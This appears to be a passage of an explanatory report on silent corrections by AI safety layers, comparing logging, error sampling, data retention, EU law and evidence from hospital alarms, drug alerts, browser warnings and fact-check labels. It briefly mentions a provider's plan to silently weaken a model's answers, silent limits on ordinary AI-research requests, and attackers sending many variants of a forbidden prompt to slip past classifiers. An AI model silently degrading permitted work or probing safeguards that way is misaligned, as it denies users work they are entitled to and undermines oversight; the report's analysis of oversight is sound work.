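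Ordinary engineering guidance covers much of this list. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends that developers log a model's inputs and outputs, the times, and any changes users make, and define who may read the logs. When an employee reviews the reply, the log should also record what they did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that technical logs are not enough for high-risk work because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for checking or repairing an output.

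Some interventions leave no original to record. When a layer masks a card number or rewrites a sentence, both versions exist. But when a company weakens a model while it is answering, as Anthropic originally planned to do silently with Fable 5, the full-strength answer never exists. To get one for comparison, a reviewer would have to run the request again without the safeguard. That takes more compute, and the new answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, since models can answer the same request in different ways. Repeated runs could show the safeguard's usual effect, but not exactly what one user lost.

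### Sampling for mistakes

Reviewers can't read every entry in a busy log, but they can check a random sample. The online shop's safety layer catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly acts on 2% of harmless ones. If the shop sends a million replies a month and 1% are harmful, the layer alters 28,800 replies, 19,800 of them by mistake.

A reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen alterations should find about 69 mistakes. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the reviewer could conclude that between 60% and 78% of all the alterations were wrong. Checking 400 would halve the margin, but 100 is enough to show that the layer needs work.

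The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, since silent corrections produce so few. It also helps to include replies that the layer left unchanged and to hide its decisions from reviewers, so that they don't simply defer to them.

Harmful replies that the layer missed are much harder to find this way. The shop's layer leaves 971,200 replies unchanged, and only 1,000 of them are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unchanged replies would contain about one harmful reply on average and would have a 36% chance of containing none. Reviewers can do better by checking more of the replies that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and adjusting their estimate for the uneven sampling. To do this, the shop has to log scores for unchanged replies too.

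### The privacy cost of keeping originals

Such a log would contain the material the layer was meant to hide, such as the shop's unmasked card numbers. Businesses also send AI models legal advice, medical records and unpublished financial results, and some chose their AI services because the provider kept no copies.

Anthropic faced this problem with Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that on June 9, 2026, the company began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. This was new only for organisations that had arranged for zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing. Anthropic wanted the records mainly to detect misuse, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works.

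By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic can keep flagged violations for up to two years.

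Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable because of the policy, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse, but they send their flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic notes that human review remains useful for clearing false positives, and many customers wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a system the month before for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

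Customer-held records are promising for auditing because the organisation harmed by a mistaken intervention also holds the evidence. However, the provider may learn about errors in its checks only if customers report them.

Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic. A classifier can therefore stop a customer's request without Anthropic keeping a copy, so checking the decision later would require the customer to have kept its own.

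A company could reduce the privacy risk by recording the rule, score and time of every intervention but keeping the full text for only a random sample. The sample would be enough to estimate an error rate. But a customer who disputed a particular reply would probably find that the company had deleted the original. A short retention period creates a similar problem for anyone who discovers a harm after the period ends.

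### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties on logging and oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, shortly before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the duties now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation, they start on August 2, 2028.

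Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It does not mention safety-layer corrections, so a provider might argue that a silent rewrite doesn't belong in the log. That argument would be hard to defend if the rewrite affected a decision about someone.

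Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This is much longer than Anthropic's 30 days, although Article 12 requires records of relevant events, not necessarily the full text of every exchange.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers, the organisations that use the system, enough information to interpret its output and logs. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to detect anomalies and override its output. It is hard to see how they could override a rewrite they didn't know about, so Article 14 probably provides the best legal argument against hiding corrections from them.

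Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep logs for at least six months and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not proof of human oversight. A deployer should be able to say who the reviewer is, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next, and to produce a record of what happened.

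Some transparency duties already apply. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the amendment did not defer the duties for systems that interact directly with people. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that these duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. But for a chatbot, the relevant duty in Article 50 is to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. It does not require the company to tell them when a safety layer has changed a reply.

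Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring notice of an intervention. Its Article 17 has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024. When a service removes a user's content, makes it less visible or suspends the user's account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's rules, it must usually give that user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, how to challenge it and any use of automated tools. Services don't have to provide a statement for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

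This article covers a familiar form of silent correction, in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them. But the article protects information that the user provided, and a chatbot's reply comes from the model.

| Provision | Applies from | Who gets the information | Does it cover a silent rewrite by a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider | Probably, if the system is high-risk |
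| AI Act, Article 13 | Same dates | Deployer | Probably, if the system is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | Human overseer | Probably, if the system is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Deployer, and people subject to decisions | Logs only, if the system is high-risk; people learn of the AI's use |
| AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | User | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | February 2024 | User whose content the service restricts | No, if the rewrite affects only the model's own reply |

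Suppose a company uses a chatbot to interview job applicants and score their answers, and a safety layer silently rewrites the chatbot's assessment of one applicant. From December 2027 the system would be high-risk, so the company would have to keep logs and the recruiter would need to be able to oversee the system. The company would have to tell the applicant that it used AI, but these articles would not entitle the applicant to be told that the layer had changed the assessment.

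If the same layer rewrote a general-purpose chatbot's reply to a question about mortgages, the high-risk duties would not apply. They also would not have applied to Fable's silent limits on ordinary requests about AI research. Article 17 would apply if a user published a conversation on a hosting service and the service then removed it. It is less clear whether the article applies when a company suspends a chatbot account over the user's prompts. That depends partly on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

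### When the log is too late

Even a complete log helps the auditor more than the person who received the changed output. Suppose the bank's rate sheet was out of date and the correct interest rate was 5% after all. An auditor who reads the log in June can find the error, correct the sheet and identify every customer who received the wrong rate, so the bank can write to them. But a customer who turned down a savings account in March because the rate seemed too low has already put the money somewhere else. A notice at the time showing the original figure would have let the customer ask which rate was right.

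Programs that use error-correcting memory don't need a notice of each correction because they nearly always get back exactly the data they stored, but people who receive a silently corrected AI reply have no such assurance.

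## Why do people stop responding to frequent alarms?

Unlike a silent correction, a warning gives people a chance to object, but it protects nobody if they ignore it. Hospitals have studied this problem for decades. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recounts a death that the American press reported in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

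### Alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of an abnormal heart rhythm. They compared each alarm with the patient's recorded heart signals and, where necessary, with blood pressure and oxygen readings, and judged 88.8% to be false.

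| What the alarm reports | Number reviewed | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| The heart quivers instead of pumping (ventricular fibrillation) | 158 | 32% |
| No heartbeat (asystole) | 792 | 67% |
| A run of fast beats from the lower chambers (ventricular tachycardia) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Three seconds without a beat (pause) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Beats from the lower chambers at a moderate rate (accelerated ventricular rhythm) | 4,361 | 95% |
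| Slow beats from the lower chambers (ventricular bradycardia) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45% of these alarms, so the total is a poor guide to the typical patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an earlier week-long count of 2,176 alarms in a children's unit. Of those, 68% were false, staff had set off another 26% while working, and only 5% led to a change in treatment.

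Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not responses. Their figures show what the nurses had to listen to, but not how many alarms they ignored.

### False alarms, frequent alarms and useless alarms

Many of the false alarms came from the monitor's software. The patient with the most alarms had a weak signal in six of the seven leads, which are different electrical views of the heart, so the monitor missed heartbeats and reported pauses. The seventh lead was strong enough to show the beats, but the software didn't use it. Ordinary movement, such as brushing one's teeth, can also trigger false alarms because it can look like ventricular tachycardia. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a reviewer could see a heartbeat on at least one lead.

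Too many alarms can also wear people down. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a proposed mechanism in which people who get many alerts stop weighing each one and react by habit. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported losing more vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, the loss of vigilance was self-reported, and the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients or busier shifts.

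Other alarms are correct but call for no action. One of the San Francisco patients had a persistent irregular heartbeat, which the staff already knew about, and a heart rate that hovered between 130 and 135. The alarm limit was 130. Over six days the patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour, nearly all of them for the irregular rhythm or the high heart rate. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, though a nurse could have done either.

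Hospitals sometimes keep an alarm after the reason for it has gone. The most common alarm in the study, with 854,901 instances, was for extra heartbeats called premature ventricular contractions. Hospitals began watching for these in the 1960s because doctors thought they led to more dangerous rhythms, and doctors treated the extra beats with drugs. In 1989 a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo, so doctors stopped the treatment. Nearly 25 years later the monitors were still reporting the extra beats, although in San Francisco these alarms were silent.

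Better detection would fix only the false alarms. A perfectly accurate monitor would still have issued thousands of alarms about that one patient's heart rate, so someone also has to decide which accurate readings don't warrant an alarm.

### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists named the cry-wolf effect after the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. In a series of experiments, Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled the shock. When the warning came again, they showed less fear.

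In the 1990s James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, some of which were false. Most volunteers answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. A minority answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

In probability matching, people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. If they can't tell true alarms from false ones, they also answer only that share of the true alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are true and a nurse answers 10 at random. On average, the nurse will answer one true alarm and miss nine.

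A less sensitive detector can therefore sometimes protect people better. The online shop's safety layer catches 90 of every 100 harmful replies, but only 31% of its flags are correct. If staff matched their response rate to that figure, they would act on about 28 of the 90. A less sensitive layer might catch only 60 harmful replies but raise just 15 false flags, so 80% of its flags would be correct. Staff would then act on 48 of the 60. This calculation assumes that staff can't check flags quickly. If they can tell at a glance whether a reply is harmful, they can check every flag, and the more sensitive layer protects people better.

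Two laboratory experiments on driving suggest that people tolerate some errors better than others. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), volunteers watched road scenes and located hazards, with a sound to warn them. When the only errors were in timing, warnings that were 80% reliable helped people find hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner. When the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit, even at 80% reliability. Hazards were also more common in one experiment than in the other, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

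### Why doctors override drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, two drugs may interact or a patient has a recorded allergy. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an analysis of 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

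An override can be the right decision. Evaluators judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides in those studies appropriate, depending largely on the type of alert. Doctors often knew that the patient had already tolerated the drug, or planned to monitor for side effects. The alerts were also often wrong or irrelevant. In another set of studies in the review, their precision ranged from 8% to 83%.

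In intensive care, the heed rate can be much higher than the override rate suggests. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors rightly dismiss about 76, wrongly dismiss about 14 and accept 10. If all 10 deserved acceptance, doctors acted on 10 of the 24 alerts that mattered, a heed rate of about 41%. That is still poor, and some of the 14 mistakes could be serious, but it is about four times the 10% acceptance rate.

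Doctors can also keep heeding an alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about painkillers for patients who are genetically slow to break them down. Doctors accepted 60% of the alerts in 2020 and 60% in 2024, with no significant change in between. They accepted 40% when the patient had used such drugs before and 96% when the patient had not. Most of the overrides therefore seem to reflect what doctors knew about the patient rather than a habit of dismissing alerts, though past use doesn't prove that the drug was safe.

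In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. They propose measuring it instead as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would distinguish doctors who have stopped paying attention from those who never found the alerts useful.

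Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue caused the overrides, doctors would override every type of alert at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, the rates varied widely, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides, though not the most overrides overall. The doctors may have been underestimating the dangers of interactions. If so, a hospital could do more good by showing more clearly how severe an interaction is than by cutting the number of alerts.

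The agency's review rates the strength of evidence that prescribing alerts cause fatigue as very low. However, it reports moderate confidence that override rates are high and that the software reduces medication errors. Doctors can ignore most alerts and still catch some errors by heeding the others.

It is much less certain whether patients benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Randomised trials, the better design, showed a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies of interaction alerts, with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly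 reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a small harm.

### The Strom trial

If doctors dismiss warnings too easily, a hospital can make the warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They studied warnings against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

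The trial included 1,981 clinicians. In one group, the software blocked an order for the second drug unless the clinician confirmed that the patient needed both, using a deliberately inconvenient method. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". In the other group, a pharmacist intervened, which was the usual procedure. The researchers counted it as a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the nearly-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the other.

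The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it promptly, two of them with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the stop was so obviously effective that leaving the other group without it would be unethical.

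At the usual procedure's success rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the nearly hard stop led them to drop about 85 more. But the measure counted every dropped order as a success, whether the clinician had avoided a dangerous combination or given up on an antibiotic the patient needed. The trial therefore shows that inconvenience changes what clinicians do, but not how often it improves their decisions.

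Some patients need both drugs, including some with HIV. When the results came out, the hospitals were still using the pharmacist procedure, in which a pharmacist calls the doctor who ordered both drugs. The pharmacist can listen to the doctor's reason, which a nearly hard stop can't do.

### Hard and soft stops since then

Stronger alerts also changed more decisions in a later study. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a hospital with three levels of alert. The mandatory level stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99% (517 of 52,146). The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so part of the difference may come from what the alerts were about, since doctors are more likely to change a plainly dangerous prescription whatever the software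 does.

Hard stops seem to work best when a mistaken stop does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that blocked repeat laboratory tests unless the doctor phoned the laboratory. Doctors called about only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. In *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, a hard stop reduced unnecessary tests for a gut infection, with no reported harm from delays. The test can be positive when the bacteria are present but not causing an infection, so unnecessary testing can lead to unnecessary treatment. Most patients can wait for a repeat test, but a hard stop on antibiotics would be riskier because some patients need them immediately.

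Hard stops may also need to be rare for doctors to accept them. One study in a review covered by TechTarget attributed doctors' acceptance of hard stops to their low frequency. The reviewers thought hard stops had an important role but recommended testing them with users and checking carefully for harm. If a hospital turned all of its ignored warnings into hard stops, doctors would probably stop accepting them, and every false positive would become an obstacle to treatment.

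### Sounding fewer alarms

Hospitals can often remove most of their alarms. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) tested filters on data from wearable monitors. Without a filter, the median was 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty readings lowered it only to 67, but ignoring mild or brief changes as well lowered it to 5. Most of the excess alerts therefore came from real changes that didn't matter much, so a better sensor would not have prevented them.

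Deciding how long a monitor should wait before sounding an alarm is difficult. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, so a monitor that waited that long would have stayed silent for the other 93%. But all 12 longer episodes were life-threatening, and Drew and colleagues considered a 30-second delay too extreme. They suggested 10 seconds, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms and still left time to respond.

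They also proposed that monitors help nurses set limits for each patient. If a patient's heart rate averages 135 and the limit is 130, the monitor could show an option to raise the limit, and later an option to restore the default when the heart rate falls. This would have prevented many of the alarms from the patient who had 211 an hour. In the meantime, the San Francisco hospital made the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm silent, since guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. It expected this change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

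Drug alert systems can issue fewer alerts without missing more problems by using more of the patient's record. The agency's review describes a 2021 comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored its alerts to each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at detecting real problems.

Fewer alerts can also change what patients receive. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial in which Dutch intensive care units switched, at different, randomly chosen times, to alerts covering only highly relevant interactions. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that, among 9,887 patients, the change reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received by 12–14%. Patients also spent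 less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations that remained. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the override rate, which a hospital could achieve just by deleting the alerts that doctors dislike.

AI filters for alerts are newer and have less evidence behind them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes machine-learning filters that learn how each doctor responds to alerts and suppress them accordingly. Researchers have shown that these filters are feasible, but only in single-site studies. If tired doctors keep dismissing alerts about a dangerous drug interaction, a filter that learns from them will suppress those alerts.

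A filter can avoid this problem by relying on facts about the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) finds allergy alerts that are probably wrong by using statements that the patient has tolerated a drug. A doctor's habit of clicking past alerts doesn't affect that evidence, although an error in the patient's record would.

Hiding an alert is itself a silent intervention, because the doctor never learns that the software found something. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* (2026) proposes a system that suppresses predictions it can't support well enough, with a planned log of what it suppressed. Staff could sample that log to find out whether the filter was hiding emergencies, which they couldn't tell from a drop in alerts alone.

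## Do on-screen warnings and labels change what people do?

Drew and colleagues could count a hospital's alarms but could not measure how often nurses answered them. Browsers can record both the warnings they show and what people do next, so browser makers have some of the best evidence on whether people heed warnings.

When someone opens a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity. If the check fails, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't determine which, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

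### Early laboratory studies

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews the early experiments on certificate warnings, in which most people clicked through. In 2006, Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes. Fifteen quickly dismissed a certificate warning without reading it, and only one participant could later recall what it was about. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (*Crying Wolf*, 2009) had 100 people look up information online. When a certificate warning appeared on their own bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3.

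The laboratory setting probably made people less careful. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those logging in with their own bank passwords did.

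### Twenty-five million warnings

In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed people on their own computers. These users had agreed to share usage statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through. Malware warnings are about sites that try to infect the computer, and phishing warnings are about fake sites that steal passwords.

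| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list with almost no false positives, so the share of people who turned back, between 77% and 93%, is close to the rate at which people heed correct warnings. That is far higher than the laboratory studies would suggest, and higher than the rate of about 41% for drug-interaction alerts in intensive care.

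Certificate warnings are harder to judge because many are false alarms. An earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one because they were misconfigured. Someone who clicks through to a familiar site with an expired certificate may be making a sensible choice, and Akhawe and Felt could not distinguish such cases from real attacks.

The two browsers' certificate warnings also differed in ways that distort the comparison. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site, but Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. That user clicks through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, although the behaviour is identical. Chrome also didn't let users click past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where people would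 probably have been most careful. That could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions.

But the warning's design also affected what people did. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning, 44% of them turned back, up from roughly 30% with Chrome's own warning.

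### Google's redesign

Google then tried to write a warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues removed the technical terms, cut the text to one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards, and changed the layout. The button back to safety became bright blue, and the link to proceed became plain grey text that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because the layout steers users towards one choice.

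Researchers tested the text and the layout separately on users of early versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group. With the old text and layout, 30.9% of users turned back. The new text in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%, but the new text in the new layout raised it to 58.3%. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the gain.

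People still didn't understand the warning. When a survey asked whether it meant that a hacker might read their email or that their computer might get malware, 49% correctly chose the hacker. That was better than the 38% for the old text but no better than guessing. Felt and colleagues had made understanding their first goal and safe behaviour their second, but they achieved only safe behaviour.

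A layout that persuades people who don't understand the threat will presumably also turn them back from false alarms. The online shop's safety layer raises 90 correct flags and 198 false ones. If a redesign increased the share of flags that staff act on from 37% to 62%, and staff couldn't tell correct flags from false ones, they would stop about 22 more harmful replies and about 50 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which for a browser user who turns back needlessly is the loss of one visit to a website.

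### Removing the option to proceed

A website can also take the decision away from its visitors. HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) is an internet standard that lets a site require browsers to use only secure connections to it. The site sends this requirement with its pages and sets how long it lasts, such as 90 days. Until it expires, the browser ends any connection to the site that has a certificate error.

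Hodges (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, recommends that browsers offer "no user recourse" in these cases, meaning no button to continue, so the user can only wait and try again. Hodges argues that a button would give attackers a chance to fool people into the wrong decision. In 2013, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings already offered no way to proceed, because of HSTS or a similar feature.

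HSTS works as a hard stop because the site's owner chooses it. The owner can prevent most false alarms by keeping the certificate valid, and loses visitors otherwise. A browser that imposed the same rule on every site would cut people off from many harmless ones. The online shop could make a similar choice about its assistant. If no reply should ever contain a full card number, the shop can set the safety layer to block every reply that does. It couldn't set the same rule for rude or misleading replies, because the layer can't reliably identify them.

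The standard does not protect a browser's first visit to a site, because the browser has not yet received the instruction and an attacker can intercept the connection. Browser makers can close this gap by shipping a built-in list of sites that have asked for the rule. Browsers accept the instruction only over a secure connection with no errors, because attackers who could set the rule for a site with no secure version would lock out its visitors.

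### How people get used to a warning

People also pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. Psychologists call this habituation. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it happens even if every warning is correct.

People start to habituate to security warnings almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. People habituated less to polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

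Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanned the brains of 15 volunteers while tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. Each volunteer saw 40 different warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed colour, gained a symbol, jiggled or zoomed. The volunteers' eyes settled on about nine points in each warning on the first day and about seven by the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The changing warnings slowed the decline but did not improve the overnight recovery.

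Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment, because a brain scan can't show whether people obey a warning. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and had quizzed them to check that they knew the rule. Each student saw about 70 permission warnings, about 26 of which included a forbidden permission.

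At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. Within three weeks, that rate fell to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and 76% among those who saw a changing design. It fell even though the students knew exactly what to look for and saw fewer than five warnings a day.

Some of this decline may have occurred because all the apps were safe, so students who broke the rule once suffered no harm and may have concluded that it didn't matter. That can't easily explain the gap between the two groups, though, since both had the same experience with the apps. A changing design does seem to help people keep looking at warnings. It may suit a safety layer that has to warn the same employee several times a day, although the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

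### Labels on false news

Social media companies usually label a post and leave it in place. A safety layer that flags a reply works more like this than like a browser warning, which interrupts people. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% for belief and 16.7% for sharing, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024) by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es.

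These effects are useful, but most people who would have believed a false headline still believed it when it had a label. Labels from a safety layer might have less effect. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes a study in which fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing more than labels attributed to AI, although the overall evidence on whether the source matters is mixed.

Labels can also make unlabelled posts look more trustworthy. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and label every false one they examine. Out of 100 headlines, 50 are true and unlabelled, and 25 are false and unlabelled, so an unlabelled headline has a 50 in 75 chance of being true, or 67%. The reader is right to trust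 unlabelled headlines more, but this trust also extends to false headlines that nobody checked.

Two experiments tested this. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of headlines on what was effectively a 0-to-1 scale. A small "disputed" label lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rose to 0.229 for unlabelled false headlines shown alongside labelled ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the label.

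The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had a stamp, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a stamp, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose even though the researchers had told people that headlines without a stamp might not have been checked.

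We can use these numbers to estimate when labels do more harm than good. If fact-checkers stamp a fraction *t* of false headlines, people will share 16.1*t* + 36.2(1 − *t*) percent of all false headlines. When *t* is below about 32%, this is more than the 29.8% they would share without any stamps. The true threshold is probably lower, because people who see few stamps have less reason to assume that unstamped headlines have been checked.

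### What an unflagged answer implies

A safety layer that flags only what it catches creates the same problem. In the online shop's case, users are mostly right to trust unflagged replies, because only about 0.1% of them are harmful, compared with 1% of all replies. But many errors are much harder to detect than a card number. If a layer catches only a small share of false statements, an unflagged answer is hardly more reliable than it would be without the layer, yet users may still treat it as checked.

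Suppose a bank's assistant gives 100 wrong answers, and employees who see no flags would catch 40 of them by checking for themselves. The bank adds a layer that flags 30 of the wrong answers, and employees heed 80% of these flags, so they catch 24. They would have caught 28 of the other 70 before, but now they check unflagged answers half as often and catch only 14. In total they catch 38 wrong answers, two fewer than with no layer.

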